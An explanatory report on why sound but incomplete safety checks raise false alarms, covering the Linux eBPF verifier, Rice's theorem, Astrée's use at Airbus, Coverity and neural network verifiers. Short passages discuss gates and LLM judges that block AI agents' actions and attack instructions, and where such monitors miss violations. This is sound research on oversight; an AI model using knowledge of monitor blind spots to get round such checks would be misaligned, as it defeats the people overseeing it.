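# The cost of false alarms in sound but incomplete safety checks on AI models

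## What a sound but incomplete check is

A safety check examines a piece of software, or an action the software is about to take, and either passes it or raises an alarm. Engineers often build such checks so that nothing dangerous gets through, and as a result the checks usually stop some safe things as well. This is also true of checks on AI models, whether they are mathematical proofs about a small neural network or classifiers that screen requests to a chatbot. The reason is easiest to see in ordinary software.

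The Linux operating system can run small add-on programs, in a format called eBPF, inside its kernel, the core of the system, where one bad memory access can crash the machine. A verifier therefore analyses each program before it loads. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that this verifier rejects. The program writes two records back to back into an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes up *u* bytes, where *u* is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte *u* and takes up at most 800 − *u* bytes, so it cannot run past the end of the buffer. But the verifier tracks a separate range for each quantity and does not track how the quantities relate. For the second record, it has only a starting point and a length that are each between 0 and 800. Adding the two ranges gives an end point as high as 1600, well past the end of the buffer, so the kernel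 refuses the program.

A check's *property* is the rule it enforces, here that a program never touches memory outside its buffer. A *violation* is behaviour that breaks the property. A *false alarm*, or false positive, is an alarm raised when there is no violation. A *miss*, or false negative, is a violation that raises no alarm. A check is *sound* if everything it passes is safe, so that it misses nothing. It is *complete* if it passes everything that is safe, so that it raises no false alarms. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) applies these terms to neural networks, where a sound but incomplete verifier never wrongly asserts safety but may report a safe network as unsafe.

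It is easy to make a check sound by rejecting every system, or complete by passing every system. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives a less trivial example of a complete check, which searches for an input that breaks the property and passes the system if it finds none. A safe system has no such input, so it always passes. An unsafe system also passes if the search misses the inputs that break the property, which is the familiar weakness of testing.

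Suppose a sound but incomplete check runs on 100 programs, and 4 of them contain a violation.

| | Alarm | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 4 | 0 (misses) | 4 |
| Safe | 12 (false alarms) | 84 | 96 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The *false alarm rate* is the share of safe cases that raise an alarm, which here is 12 of 96, or 12.5%. The share of alarms that are false is 12 of 16, or 75%. Both figures count the same 12 programs but divide by different totals, and mistaking the first for the second understates the share of false alarms by a factor of six. *Precision*, the share of alarms that are real violations, is 25% here. It depends on the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are violations, and falls as violations get rarer, even if the false alarm rate stays the same.

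### Two uses of the word "sound"

Some authors swap the meanings of "sound" and "complete". SEI, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, calls a tool complete if it finds every violation of a guideline and sound if it gives no false alarms. This reflects a different viewpoint more than a mistake. Nearly everyone agrees that a sound tool's reports are all true, but a verifier reports that a program is safe, while a bug finder reports that it has a bug. A false report is therefore a missed bug for a verifier and a false alarm for a bug finder. Smaragdakis, a computer scientist at the University of Athens, writes in a set of slides that "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder". NIST, the US standards institute, has a third usage, in which a tool may report that a weakness is present or absent and is sound if all its reports are correct.

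In this report, a sound check never passes anything that violates the property it checks for. A check is incomplete if it raises false alarms, rejecting things that satisfy the property.

### Why no check is perfect

For programs in general, no check can always finish and be both sound and complete. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved, in modern terms, that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. The result covers only properties of behaviour, so it does not apply to the length of the source code, for example.

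The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will eventually halt. Møller and Schwartzbach (2025) give a short version in *Static Program Analysis*. Suppose an analyser could always tell correctly whether a variable keeps the same value throughout a program. To find out whether some program M halts, we could give the analyser a new program that sets *x* to 17, runs M, and then sets *x* to 18. The value of *x* changes if M halts and stays at 17 if it doesn't, so the analyser's answer about *x* would settle whether M halts. This would work for every M, which contradicts Turing's result, so the analyser cannot exist. The same argument, with a write outside a buffer as the last step, rules out a perfect checker of memory safety.

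Møller and Schwartzbach show with a separate argument that no procedure can decide whether a program can ever fail, even when the program is sure to halt. Suppose such a procedure P existed. We could then build a program M that takes the code of any program T and constructs a new program from it. The new program runs T on T's own code for a limited number of steps and fails if T accepts within them, so it always halts. M passes this new program to P and accepts if P decides that it can never fail. M therefore accepts the code of T exactly when T does not accept its own code. If M is given its own code, it accepts exactly when it does not accept, which is a contradiction, so P cannot exist.

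It follows that a check which always terminates must, on some programs, miss a violation, raise a false alarm or answer "unknown".

The theorem covers programs in general and doesn't rule out proving particular ones safe. Rice added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". Cai and colleagues describe two research projects in which a solver outside the kernel writes a proof that a program like the 800-byte one is safe, and the kernel only has to check it. The proof for the 800-byte program is 33 steps long. Thousands of safe programs that the verifier used to reject can load this way. The false alarm in that example therefore comes from the decision to track separate ranges, which is quick, inside a kernel where slower analysis is impractical, and not from Rice's theorem. The theorem does mean that no improvement will remove every false alarm while the check stays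 sound.

Unlike programs in general, the common types of fixed-size neural network can in principle be verified exactly. But the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The exact verifiers that Brown and colleagues reviewed all ultimately rely on exhaustive search.

### Why "unknown" becomes an alarm

When a verifier returns "unknown", the operator still has to decide what to do with the program. If the operator treats "unknown" as a pass, violations can get through and the guarantee is lost. Treating it as an alarm preserves the guarantee but burdens people whose safe programs are blocked.

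The Linux kernel rejects any extension that its verifier fails to verify, as Jia, Qin and colleagues explain in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025). They searched the change histories of popular eBPF projects and found 72 changes that developers had made to get round a rejection. The original program was safe in all 72 cases. The most common remedy, used in 27 cases, was to split up or simplify a program that had exceeded the verifier's limits on size and complexity.

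Refusal is a safe default only when refusing does no harm itself. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) studies gates that can block an AI agent's actions, such as payments or emails, before they take effect. Ray's proof that blocking preserves safety assumes that a blocked action has no effect on the outside world. The proof does not cover delays and retries, which require a different model.

### What stands behind a pass

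The zero in the table's miss cell can come from a proof or from a test. A verifier's zero comes from a proof that covers every input in its scope, including inputs nobody has tried. A learned classifier scores each case and raises an alarm above some threshold, and its error rates are known only from measurement. If it catches all 300 violations in a test, that is good evidence that it misses few, but not proof that it misses none. A classifier that misses one violation in a hundred would still catch all 300 about one time in twenty. The violations that occur in use also may not resemble those in the test.

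Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false alarms. The resulting *conservative detector* can be sensible to build, and an operator may deliberately set it to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, but the measurement is still not a proof.

A runtime monitor, which watches a system while it operates, can enforce some rules exactly but not others. Ray's example is an assistant that sends email and moves money. One rule caps the total amount each recipient can receive in a day. A gate can keep a running total for each recipient and block any transfer that would exceed the cap, with no misses and no false alarms as long as its records are right. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the gate checks one transfer at a time and predicts nothing about the program that proposed it. Another rule forbids sending personal data to anyone who isn't on an approved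 list. Deciding whether a text contains personal data requires interpreting what it means, so the gate has to rely on a fallible judge.

A statistical bound falls in between. The operator collects known violations, has the judge score them, and sets the threshold so that the chance of missing a new violation stays below a chosen figure. The bound holds for any distribution of scores, provided that the new violations are *exchangeable* with the old ones, roughly as if all of them had been shuffled together. Ray tried the method with 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were attacks. With a target of at most 5% misses, the threshold for every judge blocked everything. With a target of 10%, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of the attacks and blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

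The 5% result is weaker evidence against the judge than it seems, because calibration used only half of the attacks at a time, which is 17 or 18 examples. The standard formula for this method needs at least 19 to certify a 5% miss rate, however good the judge is. The guarantee was valid but useless, like that of the check that rejects everything.

A statistical guarantee may cover only one kind of error. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applies a related technique to a monitor for robots and bounds the false alarms, so that at most a chosen share of successful runs will trigger the monitor. This bound doesn't limit how many failures go unnoticed, and it holds only approximately when the robot faces a task that was absent from the calibration data.

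*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for building AI systems with quantitative guarantees, ranks verification methods from level 0 to level 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1 and a standard set of tests is level 2. The first level with a sound bound on the probability of failure is level 9, and formal proof is the case where that bound is zero. A classifier with excellent test results would be near level 2, and a more cautious threshold would not raise its level.

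### What soundness leaves open

A proof of soundness concerns a stated property and a model of the system, and either can be wrong.

The property is the harder of the two to get right for AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about the edge cases. One option is to check a stricter property that is sufficient for safety but not necessary, but then even a perfect check will block some harmless outputs. Software developers faced the problem of specifying safety before AI. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety whose column the blogger egdaylight quotes, holds that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements", and that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent with each other.

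Szász and colleagues prove that a guarantee about a neural network modeled with exact arithmetic may not hold for the network that actually runs, because real hardware rounds numbers and the result depends on the order of operations. Errors in a model of the outside world can also accumulate. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering *n* steps guarantees safety with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, that lower bound is about 37%.

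The checker is also software, so it can have bugs. Cai and colleagues found 13 in the code that one of the two eBPF projects used to check proofs inside the kernel. That code skipped the check on some proof steps, and a forged proof could get an unsafe program accepted. Their replacement has a machine-checked proof that it is sound, though the proof assumes that the compiler and the original eBPF verifier are correct.

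Developers sometimes give up soundness on purpose. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (2015), in *In Defense of Soundiness*, wrote that every realistic tool they knew of for analysing whole programs made deliberately unsound choices. For instance, a JavaScript analyser may treat `eval`, which runs a piece of text as code, as though it did nothing. A sound analyser would have to assume that `eval` might do anything, which can make the analysis too imprecise to be useful.

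## How program analysers raise alarms on correct programs

A sound analyser has to account for everything a program could do on any input, without running it. The usual method is *abstract interpretation*, which Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s. The set of situations a program can reach is usually too large to list, so the analyser checks a simpler, larger set that contains it, called an *over-approximation*. The program passes if this larger set contains no errors, because then the program can't reach one. Otherwise the analyser raises an alarm, which is false if the program can't reach any of the errors in the larger set.

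### Following a program with ranges

A program's *state* is the values of all its variables at one moment. An *abstract domain* is the set of descriptions an analyser can use for sets of states. One of the simplest is the interval domain, which records only the lowest and highest possible values of each variable.

The analyser computes how each instruction in the program changes the ranges. If *x* lies in [a, b] and *y* in [c, d], then *x* + *y* lies in [a + c, b + d] and *x* − *y* lies in [a − d, b − c]. The rule for an instruction must cover every state that can occur, though it may also include some that cannot. At a branch, the analyser follows both sides and merges the results into ranges that cover both. Wherever an operation could fail, it compares the ranges with the forbidden values and raises an alarm if they overlap. For example, it raises an alarm at a division if the divisor's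 range contains zero.

Suppose *x* is a whole number from 0 to 10 and the program continues like this:

```
y = 10 - x
z = x + y
w = 100 / (z - 15)
```

Whatever *x* is, *z* is 10, so the program always divides by −5 and never fails. The interval rules give [0, 10] for *y*, then [0, 20] for *z*, and then [−15, 5] for the divisor. That range contains zero, so the analyser raises an alarm.

Each step follows the rules correctly, but two separate ranges allow 121 combinations of *x* and *y*, and only the 11 that add up to 10 ever occur. Six of the impossible combinations add up to 15, and these cause the alarm. The Linux verifier rejects the program with the 800-byte buffer for the same reason.

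A *relational* domain stores facts that connect variables. One that tracks linear equalities would record *x* + *y* = 10 after the first line and *z* = 10 after the second, and the alarm would disappear. It would not help with the 800-byte buffer, because the start and length of the second record add up to *at most* 800, which is an inequality. The octagon domain can express this, since it stores facts of the form ±*x* ± *y* ≤ *c* for any two variables *x* and *y* and a constant *c*. The polyhedron domain stores linear inequalities over any number of variables.

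These domains take more computation. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) reports that the time for octagons grows with the cube of the number of variables, and the computation for polyhedra grows exponentially. An octagon analysis therefore takes about eight times as long when the number of variables doubles.

Sometimes a technique that takes less computation is enough, if someone thinks of it. Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, in *Varieties of Static Analyzers* (2007), consider *x* − *x*, where *x* is between 0 and 100. The interval rule gives [−100, 100]. Their analyser also keeps the formula behind each value and simplifies it, which gives 0. The same technique would remove the false alarm in the example above, since *x* + (10 − *x*) simplifies to 10.

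Avoiding other false alarms requires facts that no general-purpose domain is likely to contain. Cousot and colleagues wrote a program that divides by *x* only if 7*y*² − 1 equals *x*². No whole numbers satisfy that equation, because a square never leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7, so the program never reaches the division. Their analyser still raises an alarm. They add that anyone could produce infinitely many such programs, and that what matters is precision on the programs people actually use.

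### Loops and widening

A loop may run millions of times, or for ever, so the analyser cannot follow it round by round. Instead, it looks for ranges that hold every time the program returns to the top of the loop. For example, if a loop starts with *x* = 0 and adds 1 while *x* is less than 100, the range at the top is first [0, 0], then [0, 1], then [0, 2]. To finish sooner, the analyser applies *widening*, which replaces any bound that is still changing with infinity. The range becomes [0, ∞), and the search ends because another round adds nothing to it.

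A further step called *narrowing* then recovers some precision. The loop continues only while *x* is below 100, so *x* is at most 99 when a round begins and at most 100 when it ends. Narrowing uses this condition to shrink the range to [0, 100].

If the loop instead continues while *x* is *not equal to* 100, the program behaves exactly as before. But taking the single value 100 out of [0, ∞) leaves a gap, which an interval cannot represent, so the range stays infinite. The analyser then warns that *x* may overflow, or exceed the largest number its type can hold. *Design and Implementation of a Special-Purpose Static Program Analyzer* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2002) discusses a loop of this kind and solves the problem by giving the analyser a list of thresholds where widening stops on its way to infinity. With 100 on the list, the range widens to [0, 100] and stays there, which removes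 the alarm.

### How Astrée got from 1,200 alarms to 11

The two papers by Blanchet and colleagues describe the early development of Astrée, an analyser for the C programs that control aircraft and similar machines. *Field-Sensitive Value Analysis of Embedded C Programs*, which extends Astrée to more kinds of memory access, calls its abstractions "sound but incomplete".

General-purpose analysers were already precise enough for compilers. A compiler can use the ranges of variables to remove unnecessary checks on array accesses. If it fails to remove 5 to 15% of them, the program performs those checks as it runs and loses a little speed. But someone who wants to prove that a control program never fails has to settle every remaining alarm by hand. Blanchet and colleagues estimated that false alarms on 5% of the operations in a program of a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years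 to clear.

The analyser's developers began with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume its alarms were false. They picked some of the alarms and traced them back to where the analyser had lost precision. In some cases the existing domains could express the missing fact, and a better rule or gentler widening was enough. In others they had to invent a new domain. One fix typically removed dozens or even hundreds of alarms, because a range that is too wide on one line affects every later line that depends on it.

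The analyser needed a new domain for digital filters, which smooth the signal from a sensor. A simple filter computes each output from the previous two, *X* and *Y*, by the formula *aX* − *bY* + *t*, where *a* and *b* are constants and *t* depends on the input. The existing domains could not bound the output, so the analyser raised overflow alarms on every filter. The researchers studied typical examples and found that the pair (*X*, *Y*) stays inside an ellipse, *X*² − *aXY* + *bY*² ≤ *k*, provided that *b* is between 0 and 1 and *a*² is less than 4*b*.

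The proof tracks the bound *k* through each round of the filter. If *t* never exceeds *T* in size, one round changes *k* to at most (√(*bk*) + *T*)². Because *b* is less than 1, the influence of old outputs shrinks with each round. If *k* is at least (*T* / (1 − √*b*))², the new bound is no larger than the old one, so *k* remains a valid bound in every later round. The researchers then adjusted the formula for rounding errors and built a domain that finds these ellipses automatically.

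They also had to make the relational domains practical. Their main program had about 10,000 global variables, far too many for a single octagon, because computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of variables. Astrée instead builds a small octagon for each block of code, covering only the variables that interact there. This gave 2,600 octagons with four variables each on average, which cuts the number of steps from roughly a trillion to about 166,000. Only 400 of the octagons improved the result, so later runs could leave out the rest.

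True-or-false flags caused a similar problem. A program may store the answer to "is *x* zero?" in a flag and check the flag before it divides by *x*. To prove that the division is safe, the analyser must connect the flag with *x*, and the number of cases can double with every flag it includes. Some groups had up to 36 flags, which made the analysis very slow. Limiting each group to three flags kept the analysis both precise and fast.

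The team's initial analyser raised 1,200 false alarms on the main program, which was 132,000 lines long. The refined version raised 11 alarms, or as few as 3 on some versions of the program. A run took 1 hour 40 minutes on an ordinary PC of the time, or 40 minutes if it used only the octagons that had proved useful before. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) reports that developers had since removed all false alarms on a family of Airbus control programs of up to a million lines, and that the company AbsInt had turned Astrée into an industrial product.

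### Clearing the alarms at Airbus

In *Astrée* (2007), Delmas and Souyris describe how Airbus engineers used the Astrée analyser on a control program of about 200,000 lines. Each run took about six hours. The engineers wanted to prove that no run-time error could occur, rather than find bugs, so one unexplained alarm would leave the proof incomplete.

Ignoring an alarm is also risky because one alarm can hide others. Suppose a program writes to position *i* of a four-element array, and Astrée has found only that *i* is between 0 and 10. It raises an alarm and then continues as though *i* were at most 3, since nobody can predict what a program will do after it has overwritten the wrong memory. If *i* can really be 7, the write might set some other variable to zero, and Astrée would raise no alarm at a later division by that variable. Someone who wrongly dismissed the first alarm would therefore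 lose the guarantee for everything after it.

Astrée's first run produced 467 alarms, some of which warned of overflow in a routine called SYNC. The engineers traced the ranges backwards and found that one use of SYNC had made a range about 200 times wider and the next had enlarged it further. They copied the routine into a small test program, which Astrée could analyse much faster, and confirmed that SYNC was the cause. None of the tool's settings helped. Astrée's developers found that the tool was widening too often and delivered a new version with an option to widen less often. When it widened half as often, the SYNC alarms disappeared and 327 alarms remained.

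Most of those alarms came directly or indirectly from a function that estimates values between the entries of a table. It divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries. In the case the engineers examined, neighbouring entries always differed by more than 1, but Astrée had merged all the positions in the table, so it could not rule out a difference of zero. The engineers added instructions for Astrée to analyse each position separately, and the number of alarms fell to 11.

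Delmas and Souyris described one of the 11 alarms as "obviously not a false alarm". The program read two hardware registers, checked that neither value was too small, and then read both again to divide by their sum. A register's value can change between readings, so the check did not rule out division by zero. The engineers reached this alarm after clearing 456 others.

Delmas and Souyris report that an industrial user who was not an expert in the method reduced the number of alarms to zero, although they do not describe how the last 11 were eliminated. The user needed the developers' help with SYNC. A false alarm in a second program, which converts messages between formats, also required a change to Astrée itself. Delmas and Souyris warn that any change to a program can bring back more false alarms than the settings can handle, so the supplier must be prepared to keep adapting the tool.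 Their account is good evidence that zero false alarms is achievable on a large program, but they do not say how many hours of work it took.

### Why it worked for these programs

Blanchet and colleagues argued in 2002 that an automatic and efficient tool can avoid false alarms only by restricting both the programs it analyses and the properties it checks. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect analyser for all programs, but for any finite collection of programs there is, in theory, an abstract domain that gives no false alarms. In practice, designing such a domain is worthwhile only if it works for enough programs.

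Control software suited this approach well. A program generates most of the C code from engineers' diagrams, so the same few patterns recur. When Astrée analysed the 132,000-line program, its description of the main loop included 1,900 facts about ellipses, all from the one domain the team had designed for filters. The code also avoids the features of C that are hardest to analyse. It has no functions that call themselves, never requests new memory while running, and uses pointers only in simple ways.

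The list of errors was fixed too. Division by zero, overflow and access outside an array are errors in any C program, so nobody had to write a specification for them. Engineers only had to supply the input ranges and a limit on how long the program would run. They needed the time limit because a counter that goes up every clock tick will eventually overflow if the program never stops. The proof is valid only if the input ranges and time limit are right.

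Astrée does much less well outside this family of programs. It accepts a large class of C programs but, according to *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs*, cannot analyse most of them precisely and efficiently. A chatbot is even less like the programs Astrée handles well, because its input can be any text.

### Giving up soundness to reduce alarms

Most commercial tools took the opposite course. Coverity, a company that began selling a bug-finding tool in 2002, aimed to find as many serious errors as possible with as few false reports as possible. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010), an account by the tool's makers, says openly that the tool is unsound. It could ignore code constructs that caused many false alarms, and in extreme cases it skipped whole functions or files.

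Coverity's makers could not design new domains for each customer's program, as Astrée's developers had done for theirs. At a sales demonstration, the tool had to produce good results within hours on millions of lines of code it had never analysed. Customers then typically ran it every night and expected it to finish within 12 hours. By the end of 2009, about 700 customers had licensed it, with more than a billion lines of code between them. Coverity's makers also found that users tended to label any message they didn't understand as false, so confusing reports did almost as much damage as wrong ones.

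An analyser can avoid some false alarms by being unsound. Suppose a program writes 42 to a memory location, and the analyser knows only that the location is one of 1,000 variables. A sound analyser has to assume that any of the 1,000 may now be 42. As Cousot and colleagues point out, if it had previously established that 900 of them were between 0 and 1, it loses that information, and false alarms may follow throughout the rest of the program. An unsound tool can ignore the write and keep its ranges. It will usually be right about nearly all of them, but it may miss an error that the write causes.

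Another shortcut is to assume that the computer's numbers have no upper limit. Cousot and colleagues give the example of binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining part. To find the middle, their program adds the positions of the two ends and halves the result. This works for a list of 100 entries. With 30,000 entries, the sum can reach 44,999, but the program stores it in a type whose maximum is 32,767. A proof that assumes unlimited numbers would pass this program, but Astrée raises an alarm.

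Cousot and colleagues accept that unsound tools suit a lot of ordinary software. In a program with many bugs, any tool that finds some is useful, and missing others matters less because there are always more to fix. They also acknowledge that false alarms are a burden, since a rate of only 1% in a program of a million lines would leave 10,000 alarms to check by hand. But they argue that the aim for safety-critical software is to show that no errors of a given kind remain, which an unsound tool cannot do, and they compare hiding alarms from users to burying one's head in the sand.

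Both accounts come from people defending their own tools, but they conflict less than they seem to, because the tools' users need different things. A developer who runs Coverity at night will keep testing the program whether or not the tool reports anything, so a miss is one lost chance to find a bug. Airbus uses a run without alarms as evidence that a whole class of errors is absent, and a single miss would make that conclusion false. If nobody relies on a run without alarms, soundness adds little benefit to offset its false alarms.

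### Sound analysis in 2025

In October 2025, 36 researchers from universities and companies met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, to discuss how sound analysis could serve modern software. According to Ferrara, Hadarean and colleagues' report on the seminar, *Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering*, sound analysis has become indispensable in safety-critical embedded systems, such as aircraft software. Elsewhere, many companies rely on shallow checks of the program text that can overlook serious flaws. Interest in sound methods has grown with the threat of attacks on web applications, but industrial use has not risen much.

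Jingbo Wang of Purdue University told a seminar that designers often make their analysis rules less precise so that the analysis can handle larger programs. The resulting rules are sound but incomplete, and they produce many false alarms. Patrick Cousot listed problems that remain hard after as much as 50 years of work, including widening and explaining an analyser's results.

One result from the seminar suggests that soundness sometimes has smaller drawbacks than people assume. Debasmita Lohar of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology presented a comparison of tools that speed up numerical programs by storing some numbers with fewer digits. The sound tools guarantee a limit on the resulting error, but many people consider them too cautious. The others rely on test runs and sometimes exceeded the permitted error by several orders of magnitude. With some improvements, the sound tools matched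 or beat the others on a standard set of small benchmarks. Applying them to large programs is still difficult.

When the participants voted on the most important open problems, explaining an analyser's findings came first with 20 votes. Using language models, which might help to sort false alarms from real ones, received 15. Ferrara and colleagues report that most tools can already report the type and location of a possible error. Explaining why the analyser raised the alarm is much harder. One discussion group considered an addition that might overflow, where the analyser could trace the excessive range to widening in a particular loop. The group was unsure what a user could do with that information, and wondered about an annotation that would tell the tool to "try harder here". Engineers at Airbus had faced the same problem with SYNC and had to ask the developers for a new version.

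## How neural network verifiers fail to certify safe networks

A neural network is also a program, and in one respect it is easier to analyse than Airbus's control software, because the common kinds have no loops and so the analysis needs no widening. The difficulty is the number of branches. Each unit in a typical network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple function, most commonly ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with thousands of ReLUs therefore has thousands of if-statements, and the outcomes of early ones affect later ones.

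A verifier checks whether every input in some region gives a safe output. For an image classifier, the region usually contains all images that differ from a given photo by at most a small amount ε in each pixel, and the output is safe if the label stays the same. Researchers call this property *local robustness*. An attack searches the region for an image that gets a different label, so, like any test, it can show that the property fails but not that it holds.

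A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how a verifier can fail to certify a safe network. Let *x* be between −1 and 1:

```
a = ReLU(x)
b = ReLU(x - 0.5)
y = a - 2b
```

The output *y* is 0 when *x* is negative, rises to 0.5 at *x* = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at *x* = 1. If the safety property is that *y* is at most 0.6, the network satisfies it with a margin of 0.1.

### Intervals and triangles

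The simplest verifier pushes ranges through the network, as the interval domain does for ordinary programs. Here *a* lies in [0, 1]. The input to the second ReLU lies in [−1.5, 0.5], so *b* lies in [0, 0.5]. These ranges allow *y* to reach 1, when *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. The verifier raises a false alarm because 1 is above 0.6. In the real network, *a* reaches 1 only when *x* is 1, and *b* is then 0.5.

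A tighter method keeps the connection between each ReLU and its input. Suppose the input *z* to a ReLU lies between *l* and *u*, where *l* is negative and *u* is positive. The graph of the ReLU is flat up to zero and then rises. The smallest convex shape that contains this bent line is a triangle. Its two lower sides are the bent line itself, and its upper side is the straight line from one end to the other:

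ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*)

The verifier replaces the ReLU with this triangle, which is called the *triangle relaxation*. It can then find the highest possible output by linear programming, which is fast because every constraint is linear. If *l* and *u* have the same sign, the ReLU is a straight line between them and needs no approximation.

The formula gives *a* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2. For *b*, only the lower bounds matter, *b* ≥ 0 and *b* ≥ *x* − 0.5, because a larger *b* makes *y* smaller. When *x* is below 0.5, *b* can be 0, so *y* can be as high as (*x* + 1)/2. Above 0.5, *b* has to rise with *x*, which lowers the limit on *y*. The limit therefore peaks at 0.75, when *x* = 0.5. This is tighter than the bound of 1 but still above 0.6, so the verifier still raises an alarm.

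This time the alarm comes with a supposed counterexample (*x* = 0.5, *a* = 0.75, *b* = 0). It is a *spurious counterexample*, because ReLU(0.5) is 0.5, not 0.75. Running the real network at *x* = 0.5 gives *y* = 0.5, which is safe, so a single run is enough to dismiss this counterexample, but not to prove the network safe.

### Bound propagation

To construct the triangles, a verifier needs a range for the input of every ReLU, and computing a tight range is itself an optimisation problem. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, point out that a practical network can require millions of these computations. Fast verifiers such as CROWN therefore keep only one straight line above each ReLU and one below it. They start from the output and substitute these lines backwards, layer by layer, until they have a single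 linear function of the input, whose maximum over a box is easy to compute.

The upper line is the top of the triangle, so it is fixed. The lower line can be any line α*z* with a slope α between 0 and 1. For the example network this gives

*y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 − 2α(*x* − 0.5) = (0.5 − 2α)*x* + 0.5 + α

With a slope of 0, the bound's highest value is 1, no better than intervals, and with a slope of 1 it is 3. The best slope is 0.25, where *x* cancels out and the bound is 0.75 everywhere. Newer verifiers search for good slopes automatically, as Li, Song and Li (2026) explain in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*. But no slope gets below 0.75, because lines drawn around a triangle cannot give a tighter bound than the triangle itself.

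### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019, many verifiers used relaxations of this kind. To test whether a better verifier could remove most of the false alarms, Salman and colleagues computed the best result that any method could achieve if it relaxed each layer separately. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years and used networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small photos in ten classes (CIFAR-10).

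For each image, the researchers looked for the largest ε at which a verifier could still prove the label safe. The best possible relaxation improved only slightly on an existing, faster method. Attacks needed an ε 1.5 to 5 times larger to succeed. The largest ε that is actually safe lies between these two values, so weak attacks could explain part of the gap. But where exact answers were available, the researchers also compared them with the share of images a verifier failed to certify, and the best relaxation did not narrow that gap much either. They called this limit on relaxations a barrier.

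The convex relaxation barrier applies only to methods that consider each ReLU separately, using only its own input. That input is a weighted sum of many earlier values, and the triangle relaxation uses only the range of the sum. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) used the range of every term instead. The resulting shape can have exponentially many sides, but their method quickly finds the one that matters at a given point, so the verifier never has to list them all. Their fast algorithm certified more than the best possible triangle method. They call a failure to certify a robust network a "false negative", because they treat a certificate as the positive result, so false-negative figures in this literature may refer to what this report calls false alarms.

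That method would not help with the example network, where each ReLU has a single input. Relaxing the two ReLUs together removes the false alarm. As *x* goes from −1 to 1, the pair (*a*, *b*) moves from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0) and then to (1, 0.5). The smallest convex shape around this path is the triangle with those three corners, and *a* − 2*b* is never more than 0.5 inside it.

In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved that even a verifier that relaxes all the units in each layer together, as tightly as possible, will raise false alarms on some safe networks.

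The two ReLUs above can show why if we add a second layer that computes |*a* − 0.5| + |*b* − 0.25|, using four more ReLUs, two for each absolute value. The smallest value the real network can produce is 0.25. But the triangle around the path also contains the point (0.5, 0.25), halfway between (0, 0) and (1, 0.5), where the result is 0. The real network never reaches this point, but the verifier cannot exclude it because it has only the triangle to work with at the second layer. If the property is that the output is at least 0.1, the verifier raises a false alarm.

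The error in this example is 0.25, and multiplying the output by 1,000 makes it 250. Mao and colleagues prove in general that for any number there is a network on which the error is at least that large. The incompleteness remains even if the verifier relaxes two, three or any fixed number of layers together, and it also affects networks with other common activation functions. They find two remedies: adding carefully designed units that leave the network's function unchanged, or dividing the input region into pieces.

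Relaxing units together also takes a lot of computation. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) generate 3^*d* − 2*d* − 1 joint constraints of each type for a group of *d* units, which is 4 for two units, 20 for three and 72 for four. They therefore relax only two or three units jointly in the whole network. With a limit of almost four hours per problem, their verifier solved 301 of 344 robustness problems on small networks, compared with 202 when it used single-unit relaxations. When it applied joint constraints to nearly all the units, it solved only 94, mostly because it ran out of time. A tighter relaxation can therefore leave more cases unresolved in practice. On one network, however, the version with joint constraints on nearly all the units solved all 36 problems, while the selective version solved 29.

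### Branch and bound

Most leading verifiers instead divide the problem into cases. Splitting the example at *x* = 0 is enough to prove the property. When *x* is at most 0, both ReLUs return 0, so *y* is 0. When *x* is at least 0, *a* equals *x* exactly, so the verifier approximates only *b* and finds that *y* is at most 0.5. The property holds in both cases, so the whole region is safe.

A cruder relaxation needs more pieces. Intervals still give 1 for the right half, and they need at least three pieces to prove the property, for example with cuts at 0.6 and 0.8.

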